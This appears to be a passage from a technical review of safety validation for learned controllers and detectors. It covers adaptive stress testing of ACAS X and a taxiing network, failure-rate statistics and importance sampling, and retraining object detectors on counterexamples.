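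The team reported its findings to the ACAS X developers, who already knew about the coordination fault. Lee and colleagues write that the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it, but they don't describe a specific fix or a repeat of the search on a corrected version. They offer no repair for the sudden manoeuvres, but suggest that earlier warnings would prevent some collisions while producing more alerts on ordinary flights. The results became part of the safety case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. They therefore informed decisions about the system, but the study doesn't establish that acting on them reduced its failures.

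### Searching for failures that only one system has

Lee and colleagues also developed differential stress testing, which looks for runs in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. It gives two simulators the same seeds and maximises

(R_E if the tested system fails, otherwise −d₁) + (−R_E if the baseline fails, otherwise d₂) + Σ (log p₁ + log p₂),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the tested system and the baseline.

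The search covered 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. With ACAS X as the tested system and TCAS as the baseline, 28 of the 27,000 runs ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the roles were reversed, 39 runs ended in a collision of this kind with TCAS only. These runs came from 10 separate encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which are more informative counts because runs from the same encounter can be nearly identical.

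ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS partly because it waits longer to alert. In some encounters where ACAS X failed, TCAS resolved the conflict by advising the pilots earlier. Several TCAS failures involved reversed advice. In one, the planes approached head-on at nearly the same altitude and crossed three times, because each response arrived after the situation had changed.

This comparison used a newer ACAS X prototype than the earlier searches, but it also used a different objective and set of encounters, so comparing the counts does not isolate the effect of the newer prototype.

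Lee and colleagues propose the same method for checking whether a new version of a system has introduced problems. After retraining, engineers could search directly for new failures by using the old network as the baseline and the retrained one as the tested system.

### Likely image disturbances on a taxiway

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the method to a neural network that taxis a simulated Cessna. Once per second, the network takes an image reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates distance d and angle θ, as TaxiNet does. The rudder command is 0.015d + 0.008θ. In 400 ordinary runs under varied cloud, the plane was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

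Even such a small image has 128 pixels to disturb, which is too many for a direct search. Julian and colleagues therefore had the search choose only a direction (left or right) and a limit δ at each step, where δ is the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A verification tool called Marabou then computes the disturbance within that limit that turns the rudder furthest in the chosen direction. Smaller values of δ count as more likely. A failure means straying more than 10 m from the centreline.

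Tree search, choosing between full left and full right disturbances, found no failure at δ = 0.027 but found one at 0.028 that took 26 steps. At 0.04, a constant push to the left took the plane off the taxiway in 11 steps. At 0.035, a constant push was not enough, but the search found a less obvious failure in which the disturbances steered the plane right, then sharply left.

The disturbed images showed that the network was easiest to mislead in the gaps between the painted centreline dashes. When Julian and colleagues tested this by replaying the disturbance policy from different points along the taxiway, the plane reached the edge only when it crossed the centreline between dashes. This finding is more useful for retraining than the disturbed images themselves, because it suggests collecting more images from those gaps. Julian and colleagues did not make the network more robust, but left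 that to future work.

"Most likely" has a limited meaning here because the likelihood model depends only on δ, so it treats a pattern computed to mislead the network as no rarer than random noise of the same size. In a comparison at δ = 0.035, the plane never strayed more than 5 m with random disturbances, even though the search drew 5,000 of them at each step and used the one that changed the rudder most.

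The solver can also miss the most likely failure. When Julian and colleagues gave tree search six disturbance levels instead of two, with the same maximum of 0.035, it returned a run with a log-likelihood of −249.5, even though it could still have chosen the run from the two-level search, at −147.9. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the total reward of each action, reached −166.7 with six levels, but it took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for tree search.

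### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Reinforcement learning needs many simulation steps, and each step takes a lot of computation when the simulator has realistic graphics and sensors. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first find a failure in a low-fidelity simulator and then adapt it to the high-fidelity one using the backward algorithm. Training starts ten steps before the end of the known failure, so the search only has to find a short sequence of disturbances. Each time the search finds a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier, until the search can cause a failure from the beginning. If the starting point has to move back five times in a row without a failure, the method rejects the original failure as specific to the low-fidelity simulator.

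They tested this on a car approaching a crosswalk, with four artificial differences between the simulators. The table gives the number of steps in the expensive simulator before the first failure:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Backward algorithm, reusing the trained search network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
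| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracking of the pedestrian | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

When it trained a new search network, the method needed 4.7% to 44.1% as many steps in the high-fidelity simulator as direct search did, but the study gives only one figure per case and doesn't report variation across repeated runs. In Nvidia's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, or ten hours, though no direct search was run for comparison. Reusing the network from the low-fidelity simulator was faster than training a new one in the three cases where it was possible, but in other trials it found no failure where a new network did. Koren and colleagues also warn that the method can miss failures that have no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator.

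### Searching again after the system changes

Most search methods start from nothing each time the system changes. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tried to reuse what earlier searches had learned. Their method combines the value estimates from previous searches with a new one:

Q(s) = w₀(s) · Q_new(s) + w₁(s) · Q₁(s) + … + wₖ(s) · Qₖ(s).

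Each Q estimates how much reward the available disturbances will bring in state s. For each state, a small network learns weights that add up to 1. An old search can therefore keep a high weight where it is still useful, while the new estimate can count for more where the system has changed.

One experiment used ten successive versions of a learned policy in a simple grid world, and another used a rule-based car whose blind spot shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions. The method cut training steps by up to half in the grid world and by more than a factor of ten for some versions of the car. In three of the four sets of tasks, fine-tuning only the last layer of the previous search network gave a better start than a new search but a worse final result.

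The car experiment is an easy case for reusing old searches. The blind spot always faced the same way and only got narrower, so failures were unlikely to appear somewhere new, whereas retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere. Corso and Kochenderfer also tested systems with different weaknesses, where the basic method sometimes needed more steps than a new search. Adding a learned transformation of each old search's inputs and outputs fixed this and saved up to half the steps.

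*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects an existing model of likely failures as results arrive from a new system. It fine-tunes the model when data is plentiful and reweights its predictions when data is scarce. A poor initial model can slow this down. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to steer two ships into conflict with a third over 100 traffic situations. They report that continued training improves the search and that the search can be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

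Studies that retrain a controller on failures from adaptive stress testing and then measure it again are much harder to find. Much of this literature only looks for failures, and several of its driving tests use rule-based cars, which have no network to retrain. Even the improving grid-world policy came from ordinary training, not from retraining on the failures the search found. Corso and Kochenderfer cite a closely related exception by Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), who alternate between training a controller and searching for its failures, and start each search from the parameters of the last one. In Corso and Kochenderfer's own experiments, fine-tuning an earlier search often worked less well than starting a new one, so a drop in failures in such a loop could partly reflect a weaker search.

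## Measuring whether retraining lowered the failure rate

Replaying old counterexamples on a retrained network can make failures appear to drop when the failure rate has not changed, even if the search stays the same. Suppose the old and retrained networks each fail on 2% of scenarios, independently of each other. In 10,000 random scenarios, the old network fails about 200 times. The retrained network fails on 2% of those 200 scenarios, or about four, which looks like a 98% reduction. On 10,000 new random scenarios, each network would fail about 200 times.

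The 200 scenarios create a selection effect. The engineers chose them because the old network failed on them, so its failure rate on that set is 100% and the new network can't do worse.

If runs are partly random, failures can disappear without any retraining. A scenario that causes a crash in 30% of runs will pass a single replay on the same network 70% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran each fixed test case three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in a collision. Three runs would still miss the 30% scenario about a third of the time. Replaying the counterexamples on both the old and the retrained network shows how much of the drop in failures is due to chance.

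In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show that a network can pass a replay of its past failures and still fail on other inputs. They trained neural networks to drive in a racing simulator, counting any collision with a wall as a failure, and then replayed tracks on which the networks had crashed during training. Fewer than 20 of those tracks could occur under the test distribution, and none caused another crash. On random tracks, the median network still crashed about once per 1,000 runs.

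### Controls

The most direct control is to run the original and retrained networks on fresh scenarios from a fixed distribution. Engineers should choose that distribution before retraining and keep the test scenarios out of the training data.

New random samples can miss rare failures, so a new search is also useful, though the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adaptive stress testing and another learned sampler found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none.

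Neither control shows that the counterexamples caused an improvement. Retraining also gives the network more examples and more training steps, which might help regardless of what the examples contain. Researchers can test this by training another network from the same starting weights, for the same number of steps, on the same amount of ordinary data. Suppose the old network fails on 2.0% of fresh scenarios, the one retrained on counterexamples on 1.2%, and the one retrained on ordinary data on 1.3%. Most of the improvement would then have happened without a failure search.

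### How many runs a comparison needs

If a system fails in a share r of n independent runs, the standard error of that estimate is

√(r(1 − r)/n).

A 2% failure rate measured over 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. If the retrained network fails in 1.5% of another 1,000 runs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.443² + 0.384²), or 0.59 points, which is larger than the apparent improvement of 0.5 points. Each network would need about 5,500 runs for a 0.5-point difference to equal two standard errors.

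Running both networks on the same scenarios can make the comparison more precise. If the old network fails on 20 of 1,000 scenarios, and the new one fails on 15 of those 20 and nowhere else, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is only 0.22 percentage points. Paired runs also let engineers count fixed and new failures separately.

If no test run fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is no help in bounding the failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. Zero failures in 1,000 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure in those runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would then need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second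 failure, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The rule applies only to independent draws from the stated distribution, so 30,000 clean runs of a guided falsifier do not give the same bound.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows that estimating a failure rate r with relative error ε takes about 1/(rε²) runs. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, that is a million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same figure. At one minute per run, which is realistic for a detailed driving simulator, a single machine would need 21 days for 30,000 runs and almost two years for a million.

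With too few runs, engineers may not be able to tell which of two networks is safer. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a controller that keeps a simulated humanoid standing, saved at different points in its training. 36 of the 50 never failed during random testing, so engineers could not use the test to choose among those 36.

### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in operation and then correcting for the difference. Let p be the operating distribution and q the proposal distribution, from which engineers draw the test scenarios x₁, …, xₙ. The estimated failure rate is

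r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[ρᵢ < 0], with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The cross-entropy method uses these same weights to refit its sampler. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated tests, as long as q gives some probability to every scenario that can occur in operation and cause a failure.

Suppose the old network in a taxiing system fails only when there is an afternoon shadow on the runway, and engineers fit a proposal to those failures. Retraining mostly fixes the shadow problem but causes failures on wet runways:

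| Conditions | Share of operation (p) | Share of test runs (q) | Weight (p/q) | Old network's failure rate | Retrained network's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon shadow | 1% | 90% | 0.011 | 20% | 2% |
| Wet runway | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 20% |
| All others | 98% | 9.9% | 9.9 | 0% | 0% |

For the old network, 1,000 test runs include about 900 with a shadow, of which 180 fail. Weighting each failure by 0.0111 gives an estimated failure rate of 180 × 0.0111/1,000, or 0.2%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 0.014 percentage points, and plain random sampling would need about 110,000 runs to get the same standard error.

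The retrained network has a true failure rate of 0.02% + 0.2% = 0.22%, slightly worse than the old network's. But if engineers reuse the old proposal, 1,000 runs include only about one on a wet runway, and there is an 82% chance that the test finds no wet-runway failure. The 18 or so shadow failures then give an estimate of 0.02%, with an apparent standard error of 0.005 percentage points, and the engineers would report a tenfold improvement. In the remaining 18% of cases, the test usually finds one wet-runway failure, which has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 1%. The estimator is still unbiased because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a single test will probably give an underestimate.

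*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a proposal that misses a failure region can underestimate the failure rate while the estimate's measured error looks small. Its example is a disturbance with a standard normal distribution that causes a failure if it is too large in either direction. With limits of 3 and −3, the true failure rate is 0.27%. A proposal centred on 3 almost never produces a value below −3, so the estimate settles near 0.135%.

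Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured this problem on a simulated pendulum that could fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned a proposal that covered only one side. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs, it underestimated the failure rate by 54% on average. The spread was only five percentage points, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error. Their method, in which a neural network chooses the disturbance distribution from the current state, covered both sides and underestimated the rate by 4% on average. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the cross-entropy proposal favoured intruders below the aircraft and underestimated the rate by 18% on average, with a much larger spread. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare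 event simulations* (2025) also reports that estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions.

### Choosing a proposal for the retrained system

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete driving systems that use neural networks. They simulated a stretch of highway with five other cars that imitated human drivers, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. When they switched from a laser-based driving policy to a camera-based one, they kept the method's main setting but fitted a new proposal, which is also the right procedure after retraining.

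A new proposal distribution can still miss failures. For the laser-based policy, 1.3 million plain runs gave a rate of 133 dangerous runs per 100,000 at one threshold (standard error 3.2). Importance sampling with 100,000 runs gave 108 (standard error 9.5), which is about 2.5 standard errors lower. For the camera-based policy, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than plain sampling at all four thresholds. O'Kelly and colleagues treat the results as evidence of better precision. The gaps may be due to chance, especially as the thresholds share the same runs, but missed failures would produce the same pattern.

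*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that fitting a new proposal also requires many failures of the new system. A safer system produces fewer of them. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by training a predictor f(x) of the failure probability on earlier, weaker versions of the same network. They then drew scenarios in proportion to p(x)√f(x). This method needed 750 driving runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random sampling.

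The method assumes that the final network fails in similar ways to its earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues warn that it is insufficient if this isn't true. Retraining on counterexamples could break that assumption because it targets the failures that the predictor learned from. But the assumption can still hold, because the estimator worked on the driving networks, which had already gone through a form of adversarial training.

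A simple safeguard is to draw half of the test runs from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so one failure can't dominate the estimate. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running both estimators side by side and using the plain estimate if random sampling finds several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many test runs as random sampling alone.

Error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs can also guard against false precision. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such bounds. It discusses Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the largest possible weight instead of the weights in the sample. In the taxiing example, with a largest weight of 10 and 1,000 runs, the inequality puts the upper bound 39 percentage points above the estimate. That bound is far too loose to show that a system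 is safe, but it does show how little the runs have established.

Engineers could also use a proposal distribution that does not depend on the tested system's past failures, and keep it the same before and after retraining. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, simulate ordinary traffic and, at risky moments, change the behaviour of one nearby vehicle. The probability they give a manoeuvre increases with how often human drivers perform it and how likely a model of a human driver would be to crash in response. This proposal may be inefficient if the network fails in situations that people handle easily.

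In Part II, Liu and colleagues used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. This result is a weak test of rare-event estimation because plain simulation would also find a crash about every 330 miles.

### Time to the next counterexample

Some studies measure progress by how long a falsifier takes to find the next failure. If the falsifier samples scenarios at random, the average number of runs to a failure is 1/r, where r is the failure rate. With a guided search, the average depends instead on how often the system fails in the scenarios the search chooses.

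In the taxiing example, a search using the old proposal finds a failure about every 6 runs on the old network and about every 55 runs on the retrained one, even though the retrained network's failure rate is slightly higher (0.22%, up from 0.20%). Failures take longer to find because the search still concentrates on shadows.

How quickly a test finds a failure can depend more on the search method than on the network. Uesato and colleagues tested the same five driving networks with two search methods. The median number of runs needed to find a failure was 1,000 with random sampling and 5 with their learned predictor.

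A fair comparison uses the same search method and budget on both networks and repeats the search with different random seeds. Each search should start from scratch, because fine-tuned searches often did worse in Corso and Kochenderfer's experiments. If a search uses its full budget of 1,000 runs without finding a failure, its result is "more than 1,000". Leaving such searches out of the average would make the retrained system look worse than it is.

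### Repeating the training

Training is also random, and two seeds, which set choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, can produce networks with very different failure rates. Uesato and colleagues trained five driving networks separately, and the average number of random runs to a failure ranged from 200 to 2,700. The worst network failed about 13 times as often as the best, so a single retrained network could look much better or worse than its predecessor by chance.

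A million test runs can show that one network is safer than another, but not that the retraining method usually produces safer networks. Suppose a team trains five networks with counterexamples and five with ordinary data. The first group has failure rates of 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.6%, 2.0% and 2.4%, averaging 1.6%, and the second has 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.9%, 2.1% and 2.8%, averaging 1.9%. The difference of 0.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.4, so the experiment provides little evidence that the counterexamples helped.

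Reporting only the best seed brings back the selection effect. If ten networks all have a true failure rate of 2% and each gets 1,000 test runs, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.3% on average. Engineers can still deploy that network, but they need fresh scenarios to measure its failure rate.

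## Adding counterexamples to the training set of an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. A single image can reveal a mistake, so engineers can look for failures without simulating a whole drive. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi and colleagues repeatedly added misclassified images to a car detector's training set and retrained it. These counterexamples are errors in the detector alone, so improving its score may or may not make a vehicle safer.

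### Images that come with labels

The images come from a program that pastes pictures of one, two or three cars onto a picture of a road, using 35 roads and 36 car models. Fourteen numbers describe each image: one for the road, three for the car models, six for the cars' positions, and four for brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For each road, a person outlines the area where cars may stand and sets the size of a car at the near and far edges. The program calculates the sizes in between and records the correct bounding box for each car.

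A sampler chooses the fourteen numbers. Dreossi and colleagues tried uniform, Halton and cross-entropy sampling, as well as uniform sampling with a diversity rule that keeps counterexamples at least 0.5 apart. The distance between two images is the number of differences in road and car models, plus the straight-line distance between the other ten numbers. Two images that differed only in the position of a car were 0.48 apart, so the rule would keep just one of them. Changing only the road and one car model gives a distance of 2.

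The detector then processes the image. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars that the detector found. An image is a counterexample if either falls below 0.75. With at most three cars in the image, missing one always makes it a counterexample, because recall is then at most 2/3. One false box alongside two correct ones also makes it a counterexample, because precision is then 2/3. With three correct boxes, one false box lowers precision only to 3/4, which still meets the threshold.

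### What the error table can and cannot show

Patterns in the error table can direct the sampler towards more failures. For ordered features such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis to give each feature a number that is large when the failures vary a lot along that feature.

These numbers are easy to misread. If a detector fails only on dark images, every failure in the table is dark, so brightness hardly varies and its number is close to zero, even though darkness causes all the failures. Dreossi and colleagues describe this interpretation when they introduce the method but apply it inconsistently. In one analysis of 500 counterexamples, the first car's sideways position scored 0.74 and brightness 0.45, and they concluded from these high values that the detector was sensitive to both. In another, position scored 0.77 and brightness 0.44, and they concluded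 that the detector was more sensitive to changes in the image than to where the cars stood. Comparing the failures with images the detector got right would show which features matter.

The pattern of white cars driving away on forest roads appeared 13 times among the 500 counterexamples. That count also needs a comparison, because the pattern might be just as common among the images that the detector handled correctly.

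The table still made the search more productive. Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to the patterns the table revealed, which included white Porsches, yellow Corvettes, indoor car parks and a narrow forest bridge. In 10,000 tries, this search found 329 misclassified images, while uniform sampling found 103. Halton sampling found 287, which is surprising because it ignores earlier results, as uniform sampling does. This is hard to reconcile with a separate measurement, in which Halton sampling took 92 seconds to find a counterexample and uniform sampling took 30.

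Dreossi and colleagues later built the method into VerifAI. Its users can draw training images from the error table at random, take the ones most similar to each other, or generate new ones from the principal component analysis.

### The gains on squeezeDet

The detector in these experiments was squeezeDet, a neural network designed to run in real time in a car. Dreossi and colleagues trained it on 1,500 generated images. On 750 test images from the same generator, its precision was 98.5% and its recall 98.4%.

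They then used each sampler to collect 1,500 counterexamples, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained a detector with standard augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training images. The table averages the results over five test sets, one for each sampler and one that mixes all four:

| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall | Gain in precision (points) | Gain in recall (points) |
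|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0% | 71.7% | – | – |
| Standard augmentation | 64.9% | 76.2% | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Uniform counterexamples | 74.5% | 86.3% | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Halton counterexamples | 76.1% | 85.0% | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 76.1% | 77.9% | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Uniform with the diversity rule | 75.0% | 86.0% | 14.9 | 14.3 |

Dreossi and colleagues conclude that Halton sampling works best overall because its images are more diverse. They give its gain in recall as 14.57 points, but their results for the five test sets average 13.3, which is about the same as for both forms of uniform sampling. Cross-entropy sampling clearly did worse on recall.

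The original detector had failed on all of the test images, and this selection inflates the gains over its scores of 60% and 72%. Such images are also a small part of the generator's output, since the detector failed on only about 1% of uniformly sampled images.

Comparing the retrained detectors with each other is fairer, because the test sets were not selected for any of their failures. The detectors retrained on counterexamples beat the one retrained with standard augmentation by about ten points on precision and, except with cross-entropy, by nine or ten on recall. But standard augmentation only altered old images, while the counterexamples were 750 new scenes. Without a detector trained on 750 new scenes chosen at random, it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from choosing failures.

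### Three rounds of search and retraining

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the loop using uniform sampling. In each round, they searched for failures of the best detector so far, trained new detectors with different numbers of the resulting counterexamples, and kept half of the failures for testing. The table shows precision and recall for the best detector of each round:

| Detector | Original test set | Failures of the original | Failures of round 1 | Failures of round 2 |
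|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% / 98.4% | 69.6% / 79.8% | – | – |
| Round 1 | 98.8% / 99.1% | 82.0% / 92.2% | 59.2% / 84.1% | – |
| Round 2 | 99.0% / 99.4% | 86.5% / 93.4% | 82.2% / 91.9% | 53.1% / 70.2% |
| Round 3 | 99.7% / 99.7% | 83.8% / 91.2% | 81.0% / 90.4% | 87.9% / 94.7% |

A new search also found failures in the detectors from rounds 1 and 2. Their precision on their own failures was low, at 59% and 53%, because of the same selection effect, which doesn't mean they were getting worse. Search time is a better indication of how common failures were. Building the set of counterexamples took about 6 hours for the original detector, 14 hours for round 1 and 26 hours for round 2. Dreossi and colleagues abandoned the search on the round 3 detector after more than 50 hours.

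With uniform sampling, search time is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If the sets were equally large and each image took equally long, the failure rate fell to about 43% of its original value after one round, 23% after two and less than 12% after three. This is better evidence of improvement than the headline gains because it comes from new images. However, those images came from the same 35 roads and 36 cars, which the detector may have partly memorised. There was also again no control with additional ordinary images.

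Adding more counterexamples did not always help. In round 1, a detector trained with 255 of them had a precision of 82.0% on the original detector's failures, and one trained with 750 had 80.0%. Dreossi and colleagues also found that 250 images chosen with the error table worked almost as well as 750 from uniform sampling, and they credit the table. Given the round 1 precisions, 250 unguided counterexamples might have done just as well.

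They left retraining on failures of a whole vehicle to future work. Fremont and colleagues later tried augmentation on TaxiNet, with a poorer result.

### Counterexamples from a differentiable renderer

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, replaced sampling with a calculation. A differentiable renderer turns scene parameters θ, such as the camera angle, into an image, and can also compute how each pixel would change if a parameter changed slightly. The simplest of their attacks repeats the step

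θ ← θ + α · sign(Jᵀg),

where g measures how the network's error changes with each pixel, J measures how each pixel changes with each parameter, and α is the step size. Suppose an image has two pixels, g is (2, −1), and turning the camera by one degree changes the pixels by 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. It is positive, so turning the camera in that direction makes the network's error larger.

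A second attack takes steps in proportion to the gradient, within a fixed limit. A third, adapted from a method by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Jain and colleagues used all three against two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on rendered objects such as cars, buses and aeroplanes. They changed the camera angle and the object's shape, replaced half of the training images with counterexamples, and retrained the classifiers.

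They tested the VGG-16 networks in two ways. On counterexamples made for the original network, retraining with the Carlini–Wagner attack raised accuracy from 48.5% to 95.0%. When Jain and colleagues ran that attack afresh on the retrained network, accuracy was only 87.9%, so the error rate was 12.1% instead of 5.0%. Most of the improvement on VGG-16 therefore survived a fresh attack, but the old counterexamples made it look larger. The table gives accuracies under fresh attacks:

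| Network | Retrained on | Fixed steps | Gradient steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Not retrained | 54.7% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| VGG-16 | Fixed steps | 79.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| VGG-16 | Gradient steps | 83.6% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| VGG-16 | Carlini–Wagner | 88.4% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Not retrained | 46.9% | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Fixed steps | 50.0% | 33.1% | 69.8% |
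| ResNet-50 | Gradient steps | 77.1% | 56.9% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Carlini–Wagner | 73.3% | 58.6% | 71.1% |

Retraining was much less reliable on ResNet-50. Under the gradient-step attack, all three retrained networks did worse than the original. Two of the drops are small enough to be chance in a test of 232 images, but the fall from 61.2% to 33.1% is too large for that. The paper lists the same starting accuracies for ResNet-50 as for VGG-16 in this comparison, probably by mistake, so the ResNet-50 baseline above comes from the paper's separate test on the full set of images.

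Jain and colleagues report retraining results only for their gradient-based attacks, so their study doesn't establish that gradients produce better training data than sampling. When they took five Halton samples of the camera angle for each image and kept the worst, VGG-16's accuracy fell to 27.4%, lower than with any of the three attacks. They call sampling inefficient because it needs five tries, but their attacks also took five steps.

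Jain and colleagues also attacked squeezeDet in synthetic street scenes. Changing one property, such as a car's colour or the weather, had almost no effect. Moving, turning and reshaping the cars together lowered the mean average precision from 99.4% to 65.9%. This score combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over the object classes. They then replaced a quarter of the training images with counterexamples. The score on counterexamples rose to 72.8%, but the score on ordinary images fell to 84.7%. Recall fell from 100% to about 93% on both. The loss on ordinary images was about twice the gain on counterexamples, so as a rough guide, this retraining would be worthwhile only if scenes like the counterexamples made up more than two-thirds of operation.

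### Mining existing data for hard examples

Hard-example mining also focuses training on a network's mistakes, but it selects examples from data that engineers already have. In a set of 10,000 labelled photographs, it might find 300 on which the detector does badly and give them more weight. Dreossi and colleagues mention one form, hard-negative mining, which aims to reduce false positives by adding images of things the detector might mistake for an object.

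Mining needs no simulator, and the images are as realistic as the original data. But it can't produce a situation that nobody photographed, such as traffic cones in front of an orange car. It may also pick out mislabelled images, because a correct prediction looks like an error when the label is wrong. A generator can supply new situations with reliable labels, but its images may not look like what a real camera records.

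### Generative models as the source of failures

Generative image models can produce far more realistic scenes than pasted car pictures, and since 2025 several studies have used them to find or correct weaknesses in detectors. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used one to make driving scenes that cause detection failures, and 6.58% of the images did, which would be 5 of the 76 for which the paper reports similarity scores. The images that caused failures were no less realistic by those scores, but five are too few to establish this.

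*Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (Peng, 2025) is closer to the full loop of falsification and retraining. An image generator is trained to add potholes and cracks that the detector misses to real photographs of roads. Two further networks penalise unrealistic images, since otherwise the generator could succeed by adding defects that nobody would recognise. The detector then trains on real and generated images together.

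On real test images, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.47 without generated images in the training set. Adding images from a generator that did not take the detector into account raised the score to 62.94. Using images from the generator that searched for the detector's failures instead raised it to 63.13. Targeting failures therefore added only 0.19 points to a gain of 1.47, and this difference could be due to chance because Peng reports a single score for each version.

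Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used generated images only to find weaknesses. They made 5,453 aerial images with different scenes, seasons and weather, and tested vehicle detectors on each type. Image generators don't supply bounding boxes, so other AI models proposed them and people checked each one. The detectors repeatedly did worst on urban and industrial scenes. The team then collected about 2,000 real images for each weak scene type and retrained the detectors on those. Average precision rose by up to 13%, with far fewer new images than untargeted collection needed. Training on real images avoids the risk that a detector learns the quirks of the generator, but engineers have to find and label those images.

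Generated images can also help when nobody has searched for the detector's failures. In *RailSyn*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated images of objects on railway tracks to fill gaps in the real training data. The best gains observed across nine detectors averaged 3.03 points of average precision. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) tested untargeted generated images on 449 real photographs. They raised the score by about 8% when the detector had 8 real training images per class, but only about 3% when it had 24. A gain over real data alone is therefore weak evidence that targeting the detector's failures helps. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) argues for choosing synthetic images according to a model's failures, but the large gains it reports are in artificial scenes and over models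 trained without synthetic data.

Extra training can also explain a gain in detection. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) examined methods that train a detector first on generated driving video and then on real data, which doubles the amount of training. The generated video had a negligible benefit over training for equally long on real data alone. The paper reports that its own method still improves detection under equal training, with synthetic samples making up less than 2% of the data. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), which generates video of rare driving conditions, also reports better perception, but it does not target the failures of a particular detector.

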